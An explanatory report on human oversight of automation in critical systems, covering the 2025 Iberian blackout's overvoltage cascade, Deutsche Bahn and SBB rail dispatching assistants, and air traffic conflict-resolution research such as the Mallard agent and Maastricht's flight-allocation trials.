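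Staff responded with a protocol that the Spanish and French operators had agreed beforehand. They reconnected lines, reduced exports and changed how the direct-current link to France worked. They also disconnected shunt reactors because the voltage was low. The measures stopped the oscillations, but nearly all of them also tended to raise the voltage.

Reconnecting a line spreads the same current over more lines, so the other lines absorb less reactive power, which raises the voltage. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, engineers at Comillas university in Madrid, found that more than a third of the 400 kV network in the south and centre was disconnected that morning. Some lines were out for maintenance, but operators also disconnect lines to keep the voltage down. To stop the oscillations, they therefore had to undo one of their own measures against high voltage by reconnecting lines.

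Reducing exports had a similar effect, made worse by the rule for choosing which plants to turn down. Red Eléctrica's balancing process treats the whole country as a single point and accepts the cheapest offers, regardless of their effect on local voltage. On 28 April these offers came mostly from solar plants in the south. As the plants reduced their output, they absorbed less reactive power, and so did the long lines towards France, which were carrying less power north.

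At 12:22, as the voltage recovered and kept rising, staff began to reconnect the reactors. By 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the 49-member panel that investigated for ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators. Staff couldn't connect the rest in time.

### The last minute and a half

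| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW, smaller ones lost 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnected, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnected, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, with the loss of 928 MW |
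| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected and the Iberian grid collapsed |

Each loss of generation made the next more likely because it raised the voltage. The plants connected through the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, and after they disconnected, the voltage nearby rose from under 418 kV to 424 kV. Their power also stopped flowing north, so the lines absorbed less reactive power. The higher voltage then triggered protective devices at other plants.

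*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reports that the cascade lasted about 30 seconds, while Digital Substation reports about 90. The shorter figure is consistent with counting from the Granada trip, and the longer one with counting from 12:32:00. The Iberian grid lost synchronism with Europe only 22 seconds after the Granada trip, too soon for anyone to diagnose an unfamiliar problem, choose a remedy and carry it out.

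Load shedding worked as designed but couldn't help. It is meant for a shortage of generation and responds to frequency. Excessive voltage caused this blackout, and disconnecting customers raised the voltage further because their equipment had been absorbing reactive power. Bialek adds that blocking load shedding wouldn't have prevented the blackout.

### The operator's account and the generators'

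Red Eléctrica puts most of the blame on the power plants. It says that conventional plants, particularly in the south and centre, didn't absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. It also says that several renewable plants disconnected while the voltage on the transmission grid was still within limits, and gives the Granada transformer as its first example. In Spain, the limit on the 400 kV network is 435 kV.

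The generators' side accepts much of the sequence of events but explains it differently. EPRI notes that many renewable plants connect through substations owned by third parties. In these substations, a fast voltage rise on the 400 kV side of a transformer can cause excessive voltage on the 220 kV side, where the protective devices are. Red Eléctrica infers something similar at Granada, but blames the transformer's owner for not adjusting it quickly enough. The dispute is partly about whether plants should have tolerated such fast changes or the operator should have prevented them.

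They also disagree about the warning signs. Red Eléctrica found nothing significant before noon, but the expert panel dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30. According to pv magazine, Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, spoke of instability from 9:00. A speaker in the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament, said that Iberdrola and other companies had warned Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages that morning and in the preceding days.

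In its own report, published seven weeks after the blackout, the Spanish government (2025) found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too little capacity to control voltage and that several generators hadn't done what the rules required. Red Eléctrica denied that it had miscalculated the mix of plants, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

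The European panel, whose members came from operators and regulators, found no single cause and didn't assign liability. It listed weaknesses on both sides. Some conventional plants broke a rule that they must match the requested reactive power at least 75% of the time. The rule doesn't set how quickly plants must respond, and they face no penalty for failing it. If it applied hour by hour, a plant could miss the requested level for 15 minutes and still comply, and the whole cascade took a tenth of that time. Many protective settings at power plants also departed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs.

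Some of the dispute may never be settled. According to Bialek, the panel couldn't establish why most of the plants in the third group disconnected. Spain's regulator has opened about fifty cases against Red Eléctrica and the generating companies, according to apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A*. It says the suspected breaches wouldn't explain the blackout by themselves. Bialek wrote in August 2026 that the results weren't yet known.

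The popular explanation that Spain had too little inertia has less support. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, and solar panels don't provide it. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia wouldn't have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid. Bialek thinks Spain expanded renewable energy faster than it adapted the way it controls the grid, but doesn't blame renewable energy itself.

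### What the day-ahead check took for granted

In its June press release, the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its calculations for the schedule always assume that every unit meets its legal obligations. A planner therefore couldn't discover by checking the schedule, however thoroughly, that some plants would deliver less than required.

In an invented example, ten plants can each absorb 100 Mvar, and the grid needs them to absorb 850 Mvar in the worst expected hour. If one plant fails, the other nine can still absorb 900 Mvar, so the schedule passes the N-1 test. If all ten run but absorb only 70% of what they should, the total is 700 Mvar, which is 150 short. An eleventh plant performing at the same level would raise the total only to 770 Mvar, and it would take 13 plants to reach 850.

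The N-1 test checks for one complete failure, so it misses a moderate shortfall at every plant. Red Eléctrica reports that the grid complied fully with its operating procedures at noon, about half an hour before the collapse. Compliance doesn't rule out dangers that the procedures don't measure. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More review time would have helped only if someone had used it to check how much reactive power the plants were actually absorbing.

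Operators could have found some of that out beforehand. Red Eléctrica found in its investigation that renewable, cogeneration and waste plants missed their required ratio of reactive power in about 22% of cases. If staff had measured such shortfalls in earlier weeks, they could have used the measured figure in the schedule instead of the legally required one. That schedule would probably have cost more, because extra gas plants cost money to run even on days when nothing goes wrong.

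The right question is easier to identify afterwards, however. Engineers have traditionally worried more about low voltage, and the European rules for classifying incidents, which weren't designed for such short peaks, count an overvoltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. The overvoltage that contributed to the blackout was too short to count. In Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to the panel's final report, reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

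GridOptions would probably not have found the problem either, since it looks for overloaded lines and the voltage rose partly because the lines were lightly loaded. It could have offered a dozen well-explained plans, none of which addressed the voltage rise. Comparing options helps a reviewer choose between them, but the tool only looks for the dangers its objectives cover.

### Automatic reactors and automatic disconnections

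The unused shunt reactors are the clearest case for more automation. Staff had to switch them by hand, which took time, and 42% of their capacity was still disconnected when the cascade began. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises fast. Waiting for a person to act gave Spain little protection, because doing nothing was dangerous and the action is simple enough to test in advance. According to Enlit, the panel's recommendations include automatic activation and planning that secures enough reserves for rapid voltage changes.

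But automatic devices also spread the collapse. Each power plant's protection disconnects it to save its own equipment from high voltage. This narrow task is easy to test at one plant, but such a test doesn't show what happens when dozens of plants disconnect within seconds and each raises the voltage for the rest. People usually trust a relay because engineers can examine it before installing it. To justify that trust, engineers must also examine how the settings of many relays work together.

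Spain has since changed the rules so that renewable plants can control voltage actively. By April 2026, plants with a combined capacity of 12.5 GW were providing the new service, 4.5 GW of it renewable, according to Red Eléctrica (2026). Planners can therefore schedule more plants for voltage control, including in the south-west, which has most of the wind and solar plants but few conventional ones. Planners still need to measure what those plants deliver, because a schedule that assumes full compliance could pass every check and again provide too little voltage control.

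## Railway dispatching: automated rescheduling behind a separate safety system

Railway dispatchers, like grid operators, often have only minutes to repair a plan, but their mistakes are usually much less dangerous. Before a signal lets a train onto a route, a separate system called the interlocking checks that the route is safe. If a dispatcher or a computer sends trains through a junction in a bad order, passengers arrive late, but the trains don't normally collide.

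Railways are therefore a useful test of the argument that automation is justified when there is plenty of time to review its decisions. In air traffic planning, long review times and mild consequences usually go together, but railway dispatching has mild consequences without long review. If automation is acceptable in dispatching, long review can't be the only thing that justifies it.

### Repairing the timetable when a train runs late

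Planners build a timetable months ahead so that no two trains need the same piece of track at the same time. They can also check later changes before any train runs. Balsiger and Abels describe a planning tool at Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) that generates new timetables to allow for building work or extra trains, and automatically checks that each one is feasible.

A late train may need a track at the time planned for another train. The dispatcher then has to choose a route and schedule for each train, given where the trains are now, so that no two occupy the same track at once and delays are as small as possible. *Conflict-based search for real-time railway dispatching* (Luteberget, Ventura and Mannino, 2024) defines the problem this way.

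In an invented example, an express is due at a junction at 10:00 but will arrive at 10:05. A freight train is due at 10:04. The express occupies the junction for 2 minutes and the freight train for 5. The freight train then turns onto a single-track branch and reaches the far end 12 minutes after entering the junction. A regional train waits there to depart in the opposite direction at 10:16.

If the freight train goes first, the express has to wait until 10:09. If the express goes first, the freight train enters at 10:07 and clears the branch at 10:19, so the regional train leaves 3 minutes late.

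| Order | Express | Freight | Regional | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight first | 9 min | 0 min | 0 min | 9 min |
| Express first | 5 min | 3 min | 3 min | 11 min |

Sending the express first delays the two trains at the junction by a total of 8 minutes instead of 9, but counting the regional train's delay makes it the worse choice. On a busy line, the regional train may delay others in turn, and the dispatcher has to work this out before 10:04.

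### Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistant

DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn (DB) company that runs most of Germany's tracks, uses an assistant called ADA-PMB to recommend changes in the order of trains, their tracks or their lines. According to *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025), the software takes a snapshot of the traffic and lists each train's possible routes and speeds. It then searches for the combination with the least total delay at passenger and freight stops, taking the trains' priorities into account.

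The software searches for at most 60 seconds, so it can't always find the best plan. It uses a plan only if it can prove that the plan is within 10% of the best possible one. For example, if the plan has 100 minutes of total delay, the software must have shown that no plan could have less than 90. It then compares the plan with the latest train positions, because the trains have moved during the calculation.

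Machine learning only suggests speeds that may help the software find a good plan sooner, and the software can ignore them. A poor suggestion therefore wastes some of the 60 seconds but doesn't make an invalid plan acceptable. Zieger and Richta rejected a pure machine-learning system partly because DB InfraGO must treat all train companies equally, and equal treatment would be hard to prove if nobody could explain the system's choices.

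Looking 20 minutes ahead is often enough, since too much can change over a longer period. But the dispatcher has less than 20 minutes to review a recommendation. Recommendations appear in a separate window, so the dispatcher has to find the trains on the main display, judge the recommendation and telephone the signaller, who controls the signals in a smaller area.

Suppose the software makes its recommendation for the junction at 9:50, the signaller must set the route by 10:02 and a call takes 2 minutes. The dispatcher then has 10 minutes to review the recommendation. If five recommendations arrive together with the same deadline, the calls take 10 of the 12 minutes, which leaves 24 seconds to review each recommendation. Zieger and Richta report that dispatchers leave recommendations unused, especially when stress is high and there are many conflicts, which is when DB InfraGO most wants the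 assistant to help.

DB InfraGO plans to put the recommendations on the main display and replace most calls with a button. If the dispatcher accepts a recommendation, it goes to the signaller, who can then accept or reject it. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* gives a target date of the end of 2027. It lists four regions where the tool already supports staff, including the Frankfurt area and the line from Munich to Lindau.

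Parts of the Munich–Lindau line have no dispatcher monitoring them. According to slides by Richta (2025), signallers there have used the recommendations themselves since 2025. This gives them help they previously lacked, but only one person, rather than two, reviews each recommendation.

### What DB's figures show

DB InfraGO has published the number of recommendations that staff did not follow, a figure the FAA left out of its early results for SMART. In an analysis of merging advice around Frankfurt, Richta counts 7,183 cases in which staff followed the recommendation and 3,048 in which they didn't. Dispatchers accepted about 70% of the recommendations, so they evidently don't approve everything. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones, and in some of the accepted cases they might have chosen the same order without the software.

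Trains that ran as the software proposed gained an average of about 100 seconds against the timetable, according to DB's own statistical estimate. The effect varied widely between locations. It was strongest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station, where many trains begin or end their journeys.

The 100 seconds may overstate the benefit. If dispatchers ignore more recommendations when traffic is chaotic, the cases where they followed the advice were easier, and those trains might have recovered some time anyway. Richta also doesn't report whether the average includes the trains that had to give way. DB could settle both questions by switching the recommendations on or off at random, a whole day at a time, and comparing the total delay of all trains.

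DB has a second tool, KI Dispo, for the companies that run the trains. According to Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024), KI Dispo is meant to improve punctuality for passengers, while ADA-PMB is meant to improve it across the network. KI Dispo is apparently the tool that Pitane Blue (2023) credits with avoiding 58,000 minutes of delay in 2022 on the suburban networks of Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich.

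That comes to about 159 minutes a day. Munich's central line alone carries around 900 trains a day, so even if the whole saving had occurred there, it would have averaged less than 11 seconds per train. The benefit probably comes mostly on disrupted days, when it would be more noticeable. The total is also the company's estimate, because nobody can observe how the same trains would have run without the tool.

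### SBB's Rail Control System

SBB developed its Rail Control System (RCS) in 2009, according to the International Railway Journal. The part that dispatchers use, RCS Dispo, compares the actual state of the network with the desired one. Global Railway Review reports that it forecasts the movements of some 4,000 trains within a second. It also detects when two trains will need the same track, or when a late arrival will break a connection, and suggests how to resolve the track conflicts.

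The forecast is much faster than ADA-PMB's calculation because predicting where trains will go on their present plans requires one calculation for each train, whereas choosing the best new plan requires searching a huge number of combinations.

Other parts of SBB's RCS recommend speeds to drivers and manage trains at bottlenecks such as the western approach to Zurich. The system is well established, and operators in Belgium and Germany have bought it, but its functions are much better documented than its effect on delays.

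SBB has automated the setting of routes much more than the decisions behind them. According to an older description on railweb.ch, software sets about 80% of train paths using the train's number, and staff set the rest individually. Nobody approves each automated route in advance, but the software is carrying out a plan that people have already made.

Staff seem to prefer this division. Fischer, Brüngger and colleagues held workshops with the Swiss railways SBB and BLS for *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion in der Verkehrssteuerung im Bahnbetrieb* (2017). The workshops led to a recommendation to leave dispatching decisions to people and automate their execution.

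### Live service and the Flatland simulator

Some researchers go further and train software to reschedule traffic by itself. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention experiments with multi-agent reinforcement learning in Flatland, a railway simulator. The method is similar to that of the TAPAS prototypes.

In the Flatland simulator, researchers can let the software make millions of bad decisions without delaying any passengers. But a good result there doesn't show that the software would work with late position reports, missing drivers and a signaller already on the phone. Zieger and Richta cite a 2019 review that found far more publications on railway optimisation than successful uses of it.

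| System | What the software does | Human role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-PMB (DB) | Recommends train order, tracks and lines | Dispatcher approves; signaller checks and carries out | Live in several regions |
| KI Dispo (DB) | Recommends measures to train companies | Staff decide | Live on suburban networks |
| RCS Dispo (SBB) | Forecasts conflicts and suggests solutions | Dispatcher decides | Live across the network |
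| Route setting (SBB) | Sets planned routes automatically | Staff supervise and set exceptions | Live |
| Flatland | Tests rescheduling methods on simulated trains | None needed in operation | Research only |

### How interlocking limits the harm

A train can't steer, and at high speed it can't stop within the distance its driver can see. Its safety depends on a clear track ahead and on the correct position of the points, the movable rails that direct it from one track to another. A safety system called the interlocking enforces these conditions. Railway News' *The Digital Navigator* (2025) describes route setting as a layer above the interlocking. Route setting plans efficient paths, while the interlocking prevents unsafe movements.

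When someone requests a route, the interlocking checks that no other train occupies it and that no conflicting route is already set. It then moves the points if necessary and locks them. The signal can clear only after these steps, and the points stay locked until the train has passed. The interlocking follows the same procedure whether a signaller or a computer requests the route.

If faulty dispatching software requests the junction for both the express and the freight train at 10:05, the interlocking sets one route and blocks the other. One train waits at a red signal, so the software's serious mistake causes only a few minutes of delay.

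The interlocking checks a short list of conditions against the present state of the track, regardless of whether the dispatching plan is sensible. Engineers can test these checks thoroughly before the interlocking enters service. A grid relay is similar in this respect, but the interlocking has an important advantage. If it can't confirm that the conditions are met, it usually keeps the train stationary, which is normally safe, whereas disconnecting a power plant can make the rest of the grid less stable.

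This is a good argument for letting software reschedule trains without approval of each decision. Requiring approval prevents some bad decisions, but it also causes delay when dispatchers are too busy to respond. If mistakes normally cause nothing worse than delay, a railway can compare the delay they cause with the delay avoided by not waiting for approval. Software whose unreviewed decisions add 50 minutes of delay a day but prevent 200 would be worth using.

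Neither ADA-PMB nor RCS Dispo fully tests the argument, because people still make the decisions. In DB's process, the signaller must also check that a recommendation is safe before carrying it out. Before removing the signaller, DB would need to know how often signallers catch a danger that the interlocking would have missed.

### Where the protection ends

Interlocking prevents collisions but not deadlocks. Suppose a station on a single-track line has two tracks, and software sends two eastbound trains into it while a westbound train approaches from the other side. The westbound train can't enter because both tracks are full, and the eastbound trains can't leave because the westbound train is on the line ahead. The interlocking allowed each move because each was safe, but now no train can go forward until one reverses.

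Engineers call this a deadlock. *Spurplan-4*, a project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), studies deadlocks that arise in simulations of disrupted traffic, including after KI Dispo's interventions. Finding them in simulation is safer, because a deadlock in service could leave hundreds of passengers stuck between stations. On a hot day without air conditioning, a long delay can make passengers ill, and those who climb out onto the track face a danger that the interlocking wasn't designed to prevent.

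A decision that works locally can also spread disruption. The Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a German group on railway reliability, found that regional dispatching sometimes produces poor results for the whole network. It recommends giving one person responsibility for a train throughout its journey, for example a freight train from the port of Hamburg to the Austrian border.

ADA-PMB has a version of the same problem. It can't calculate the whole network in 60 seconds, so DB InfraGO divides the tracks into areas that the software handles separately. Each area receives information about the trains coming from its neighbours, but no information goes back about the problems those trains will cause. The software also ignores conflicts over trains and crews, partly because it lacks the data. In the example, it would not account for the freight train's driver having to take over another train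 at 10:30.

The argument for automation also depends on a working interlocking. If a fault makes an occupied track appear clear, the interlocking may let a second train onto it. ADA-PMB probably wouldn't provide independent protection, because it gets train positions and routes from the operation centres and would rely on the same false report.

When signalling equipment fails visibly, staff may have to authorise train movements by hand under special rules. Safety then depends much more on people following a procedure correctly, often while delays build up and they are handling frequent phone calls. A railway that normally lets software act without human approval would have good reason to require it until the interlocking is fully working again.

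### From choosing the order to setting the rules

Mussi and colleagues describe a highly automated arrangement that railway operators are exploring, in which software detects a problem, chooses a remedy and carries it out. Supervisors would review the software's performance and adjust its priorities, delay thresholds or recalculation method. They would review the rule instead of each decision, as European flow managers do with CASA.

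Small changes to a rule can have large effects. Suppose the software multiplies each minute of the express's delay by a weight $w$ and counts the other trains' minutes once. Sending the freight train first then costs $9w$, and sending the express first costs $5w + 3 + 3$. The express should go first when

$$9w > 5w + 6, \quad \text{so} \quad w > 1.5$$

A supervisor who raises the weight from 1.4 to 1.6 reverses this decision and others like it across the network. Counting passengers has a similar effect. With 400 people on the express and 60 on the regional train, sending the freight train first causes 3,600 passenger-minutes of delay, compared with 2,180 if the express goes first.

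Thresholds can produce stranger results. If the railway counts a train as punctual until it is 6 minutes late, sending the express first makes all three trains punctual, even though their total delay is greater. Once a train has passed the threshold, further delay doesn't worsen the score, so software that only maximised the number of punctual trains might keep a train that is already 9 minutes late waiting for an hour. The supervisor would have to notice this and add a limit.

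Reviewing results afterwards can reveal problems that nobody would see in a single decision. A freight train that loses 3 minutes at each of 20 junctions is an hour late, even though each decision may look reasonable. Monthly totals for each company would also help show whether the software favours some of them. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is responsible for checking ADA-PMB's neutrality.

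The disadvantage is that a bad rule operates until someone corrects it. If a wrong weight adds 2 minutes of delay in each of 50 decisions a day, it causes 700 minutes of delay between weekly reviews. A supervisor can catch the error sooner by reviewing daily or by setting an alarm for an unusual rise in delay.

Supervisors must also be able to take over when the rules no longer fit the situation. Fischer and colleagues warn that people who mostly monitor automation can lose skills and awareness of the traffic, which the controllers in TAPAS also feared. Fischer and colleagues argue that staff should plan and carry out some of the work themselves. On a railway, this could mean dispatching one area by hand on ordinary days, which would cause some extra delay.

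For large disruptions, the Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn wants infrastructure and train companies to agree in advance on plans for particular closures, covering which trains still run, where they turn back, which platforms are long enough and when buses replace trains. Staff could then put a plan into effect immediately instead of negotiating it during the disruption. Munich's suburban railway already uses such plans. The taskforce expects them to stop delays from spreading, but not to improve punctuality on normal days. Dispatchers would still have to improvise when a closure matches none of the plans.

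## Air traffic controllers and AI that resolves conflicts within minutes

A wrong instruction from an air traffic controller can bring two aircraft too close together within minutes, and the aircraft can't stop while the controller works out a better one. When a railway dispatcher makes a bad decision, the interlocking can hold a train at a red signal until someone finds a better option.

If automation needs long review to be acceptable, resolving conflicts within minutes should be one of the hardest jobs to automate, but researchers are trying. Some of their software tests every plan in simulation before proposing it, which does part of the checking that people have no time for. Other software handles only the easier flights and leaves the rest to the controller.

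### Where the minutes go

A controller first has to predict which aircraft will come too close. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps, based on observations of two controllers at EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. Controllers compare altitudes first, since aircraft that stay at different levels can't conflict. If the levels cross, they check whether the tracks converge before comparing speeds, which takes more effort.

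Next, controllers decide whether to act at once. Some predicted conflicts disappear when the wind changes or another flight gets a new instruction, so waiting can save everyone work. Busy controllers tend to act immediately so they don't have to keep watching the problem. Most conflicts are familiar and have a standard solution. An unfamiliar one takes longer because the controller has to invent a solution and check that it doesn't cause another conflict.

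The controller then gives the instruction, called a clearance, usually by radio. The pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes, then watches the radar to see whether the aircraft complies.

Suppose two aircraft at the same level are flying towards each other at 450 knots each. They approach at 15 nautical miles a minute, so six minutes before they would breach the 5-mile limit, they are 95 miles apart. The controller decides to have one of them climb 1,000 feet. The times below are invented, except the climb time, which is based on the climb rate assumed in TAPAS.

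| Step after the decision | Time |
|---|---|
| Controller gives the clearance | 10 s |
| Pilot reads it back | 10 s |
| Pilot starts the climb | 10 s |
| Aircraft climbs 1,000 feet | 60 s |
| Lead time | 90 s |

The last time to decide is therefore 90 seconds before the loss of separation, the moment when the aircraft breach the limits. At Maastricht, one alert appears about six minutes before the loss of separation, which leaves four and a half minutes for review. A last-resort alert appears two minutes before, which leaves 30 seconds, or 10 if the pilot mishears the clearance and the pilot and controller have to repeat their messages. Aircraft 5 miles apart and closing at this speed would meet in 20 seconds, which is why airliners also carry a collision avoidance system that instructs pilots directly.

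Controllers can spot a conflict within seconds. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij's (2025) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports an experiment in which ten Maastricht controllers looked at still images of traffic and said whether any aircraft were in conflict. The median response time was 1.5 seconds with two aircraft, 2.5 with three and 3.6 with four.

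Those times are shorter than a working controller could expect, because De Rooij used each controller's fastest attempt at each picture and the participants had nothing else to do. Four aircraft also form only 6 pairs, whereas 20 form 190. Controllers can dismiss most pairs by altitude, but they have to keep talking to pilots and handing flights over while they look. If three other tasks take a minute each, only 90 seconds of the four and a half minutes remain. Software that proposes a solution can save some of the thinking, but the controller still has to check the proposal within the same lead time.

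### How Mallard searches for a safe plan

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a research agent called Mallard that does much of this checking itself. (To controllers, "tactical" means acting on aircraft within minutes.) Kent, De Ath and colleagues at the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS published the design in January 2026. Unlike the ten-minute prototype in TAPAS, which learned by trial and error, Mallard follows rules drawn from controllers' methods and simulates the result of an action before committing to it.

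Mallard needs airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side of its centreline. This replaces a huge choice of headings with a short list of lanes, levels and speeds.

Mallard first gives every aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic. It then simulates up to an hour of flight in a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the sector. The simulation includes aircraft that will enter the sector within 15 minutes, and Mallard repeats it with different winds, slow pilot responses and a loss of radio contact. If radio contact is lost, the aircraft must stay safely apart for 15 minutes without further instructions.

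If the simulation shows conflicts, Mallard starts with the earliest. It classifies the conflict by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative direction and relative speed, then works down a ranked list of solutions. For two aircraft meeting head-on, the first choice is to move each into the lane on its own left. Because they face opposite ways, this moves them to opposite sides, into lanes 7 miles apart. The navigation standard keeps each aircraft within 1 mile of its lane, so at least 5 miles remain between them.

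Mallard then simulates the whole sector again. If one of the aircraft would now conflict with a third, Mallard tries to solve that conflict too, up to three successive changes. If this fails, it goes back and tries the next solution on the list, such as making one aircraft descend. It accepts the first plan that is safe for every aircraft, even if a more efficient one exists. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller, which the researchers count as a failure.

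With six possible solutions for each conflict, the full search could take $1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259$ simulations of the sector, each run under several conditions. Mallard is supposed to repeat its cycle every few seconds. Kent and colleagues expect most conflicts to have simple solutions and expect the rules to eliminate many options, but they don't report how long the search takes.

Mallard's plans also use conditions instead of clock times. An aircraft might turn back to its route "when lateral separation exceeds 5 NM" rather than at 10:06. A controller's approval can therefore remain valid if the wind delays the aircraft by a minute.

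Simulation can't fully replace review. If a plan would fail in 3% of real conditions and Mallard tests it under 100 of them chosen at random, the plan has about a 5% chance ($0.97^{100}$) of passing every test. If the model has an error, such as the wrong climb rate for a heavy aircraft, more simulations would repeat it.

### What the controller would see, and what testing has shown

Kent and colleagues designed two displays. The first, for training and later analysis, would let a controller replay each conflict, see how Mallard classified it and which solution it chose, and inspect the chain of conditions in each aircraft's plan. The second, for live use, would show only the proposed paths, the points where aircraft will need clearances, the clearances ready to issue, and any conflicts with suggested solutions.

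The live display shows Mallard's planned actions and gives the reasons only if the controller asks. Kent and colleagues argue that showing the full reasoning would be a needless mental burden during routine work. The controllers in TAPAS would probably agree, since they too preferred brief facts and one recommended action. With 90 seconds to decide, a controller can check whether two paths stay apart, but can hardly check whether the software was right to reject four other solutions.

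Like the preview in TAPAS, the live display can't be more accurate than the model behind it. The controller would have to notice a wrong climb rate from experience or another tool.

The evidence for Mallard is still limited. Its developers walked British controllers and instructors through example scenarios, and the controllers said its logic broadly resembled their own. In early tests on a few simple training scenarios, it solved conflicts without creating new ones. Kent and colleagues give neither the number of controllers nor a success rate.

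Mallard's developers plan to test it on the full set of scenarios in a course modelled on the training of British controllers, with instructors judging its solutions and comparing them with human ones. They also still have to test the displays with controllers. In January 2026 Mallard was therefore a partly built research system, far from ready to handle real flights. It also isn't meant for equipment failures or for severe weather that forces aircraft off the fixed routes, so people or other tools would have to take over in those conditions.

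The tools already in control rooms are more limited. According to de Rooij, Maastricht introduced a display in 2024 that shows which combinations of altitude and heading will be free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. The controller still chooses the combination, which roughly corresponds to level 1 on SESAR's scale.

### Delegating some of the flights

Maastricht is also developing a system called ARGOS, which would eventually control simple flights by itself and leave complex ones to people. A simple flight might cross the sector at a constant altitude, while a complex one might climb through several streams of traffic. De Rooij tested this kind of division with the centre's controllers.

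In the first simulation, six controllers each spent 90 minutes handling the same traffic, with 15 to 30 flights in the airspace at once. They could hand any flight to the software and take it back at any time. The software kept its own flights apart by changing their altitude, but it couldn't give them shortcuts. If one of its flights conflicted with one of the controller's, the controller had to resolve the conflict.

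Coloured labels suggested whether the controller or the software should handle each flight. For two controllers, the suggestions depended on how much the flight had to climb or descend. For another two, they depended on the sector, with the software responsible for one sector and the controller for the other. For the remaining two, the labels suggested handling every flight by hand or delegating every flight to the software.

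Most of the controllers ignored the suggestions. Together they delegated about 77% of flight time but issued 51% of the clearances themselves. They often took a flight back for less than a minute, gave it a shortcut and returned it to the software. The amount of traffic they delegated is therefore a poor measure of how much work they gave up. Their reported workload also didn't clearly fall as they delegated more.

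De Rooij writes in the summary that a majority rejected the division by sector, but in the detailed results only three of the six controllers rejected it outright. Two saw some use for it when one sector was especially busy, and one didn't comment. Those who objected said the choice should depend on the traffic situation rather than geography. The one controller who largely followed a sector division also found it hard to handle a single manual flight surrounded by automated ones.

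All six controllers preferred to handle climbing and descending flights themselves and delegate simple ones. In another experiment, fifteen controllers rated the complexity of individual flights. They broadly agreed on which were the simplest and the most complex, and their ratings seemed to depend most on nearby traffic that might interact with the flight. A centre may therefore not need a separate allocation rule for each controller.

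De Rooij used this result in a final simulation with fourteen controllers, who each handled the same 25 minutes of traffic twice. In one run, the software handled flights with little change of altitude and those to or from Amsterdam. In the other, a program predicted which flights would come near each other and assigned each such pair together, either to the controller or to the software. The software handled about half the traffic in each run.

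The controllers preferred the second division, which also produced slightly more efficient routes. This supports their objection to dividing traffic by geography, because a conflict is easier to solve when one side can move both aircraft. But the controllers couldn't change the allocation, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have chosen to follow better suggestions.

### How British controllers decide when to trust a tool

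Controllers already use software that is sometimes wrong. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and held discussions with twelve of them. One controller said at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed were never real, so users had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another, who thought a tool was right 90% of the time, had learned where to be careful with it.

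Procter and Rouncefield call these differences "trust contours". A controller may, for example, rely on a tool when the aircraft are in level flight but check it when one is climbing. Controllers can calibrate their trust in this way even if the tool is imperfect.

Controllers learn much of this from colleagues. British controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, and they exchange tips about what a tool does well and where it has misled them. Their trust in each other is similarly specific. In a follow-up study, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) found that controllers use more shortcuts with an experienced colleague whose style they know. With someone new, they work more formally and rely on the training and assessment that qualified that person.

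Controllers are also taught never to base a decision on tools alone. When in doubt, they compare one tool with another, which helps most if the tools rely on different data.

These studies explain how controllers form their judgements, but they don't measure how often the judgements are right. Controllers' way of judging may also work less well for more reliable software, because they see fewer of its mistakes. If a tool gives 50 alerts a shift and 10% are wrong, a controller sees five mistakes a shift and can soon learn the pattern. With an AI that gives as many recommendations but gets only one in 10,000 wrong, the controller sees a mistake about once in 200 shifts. Controllers on the same watch would learn faster by pooling their experience, but a software update could change the kinds of mistakes the AI makes before anyone had learned them.

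### Bainbridge's argument and the evidence for it

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so the operator has to step in when a situation is too difficult for the machine. But the operator may not have followed how the problem developed, and gets less practice as the automation improves because the machine does more of the ordinary work.

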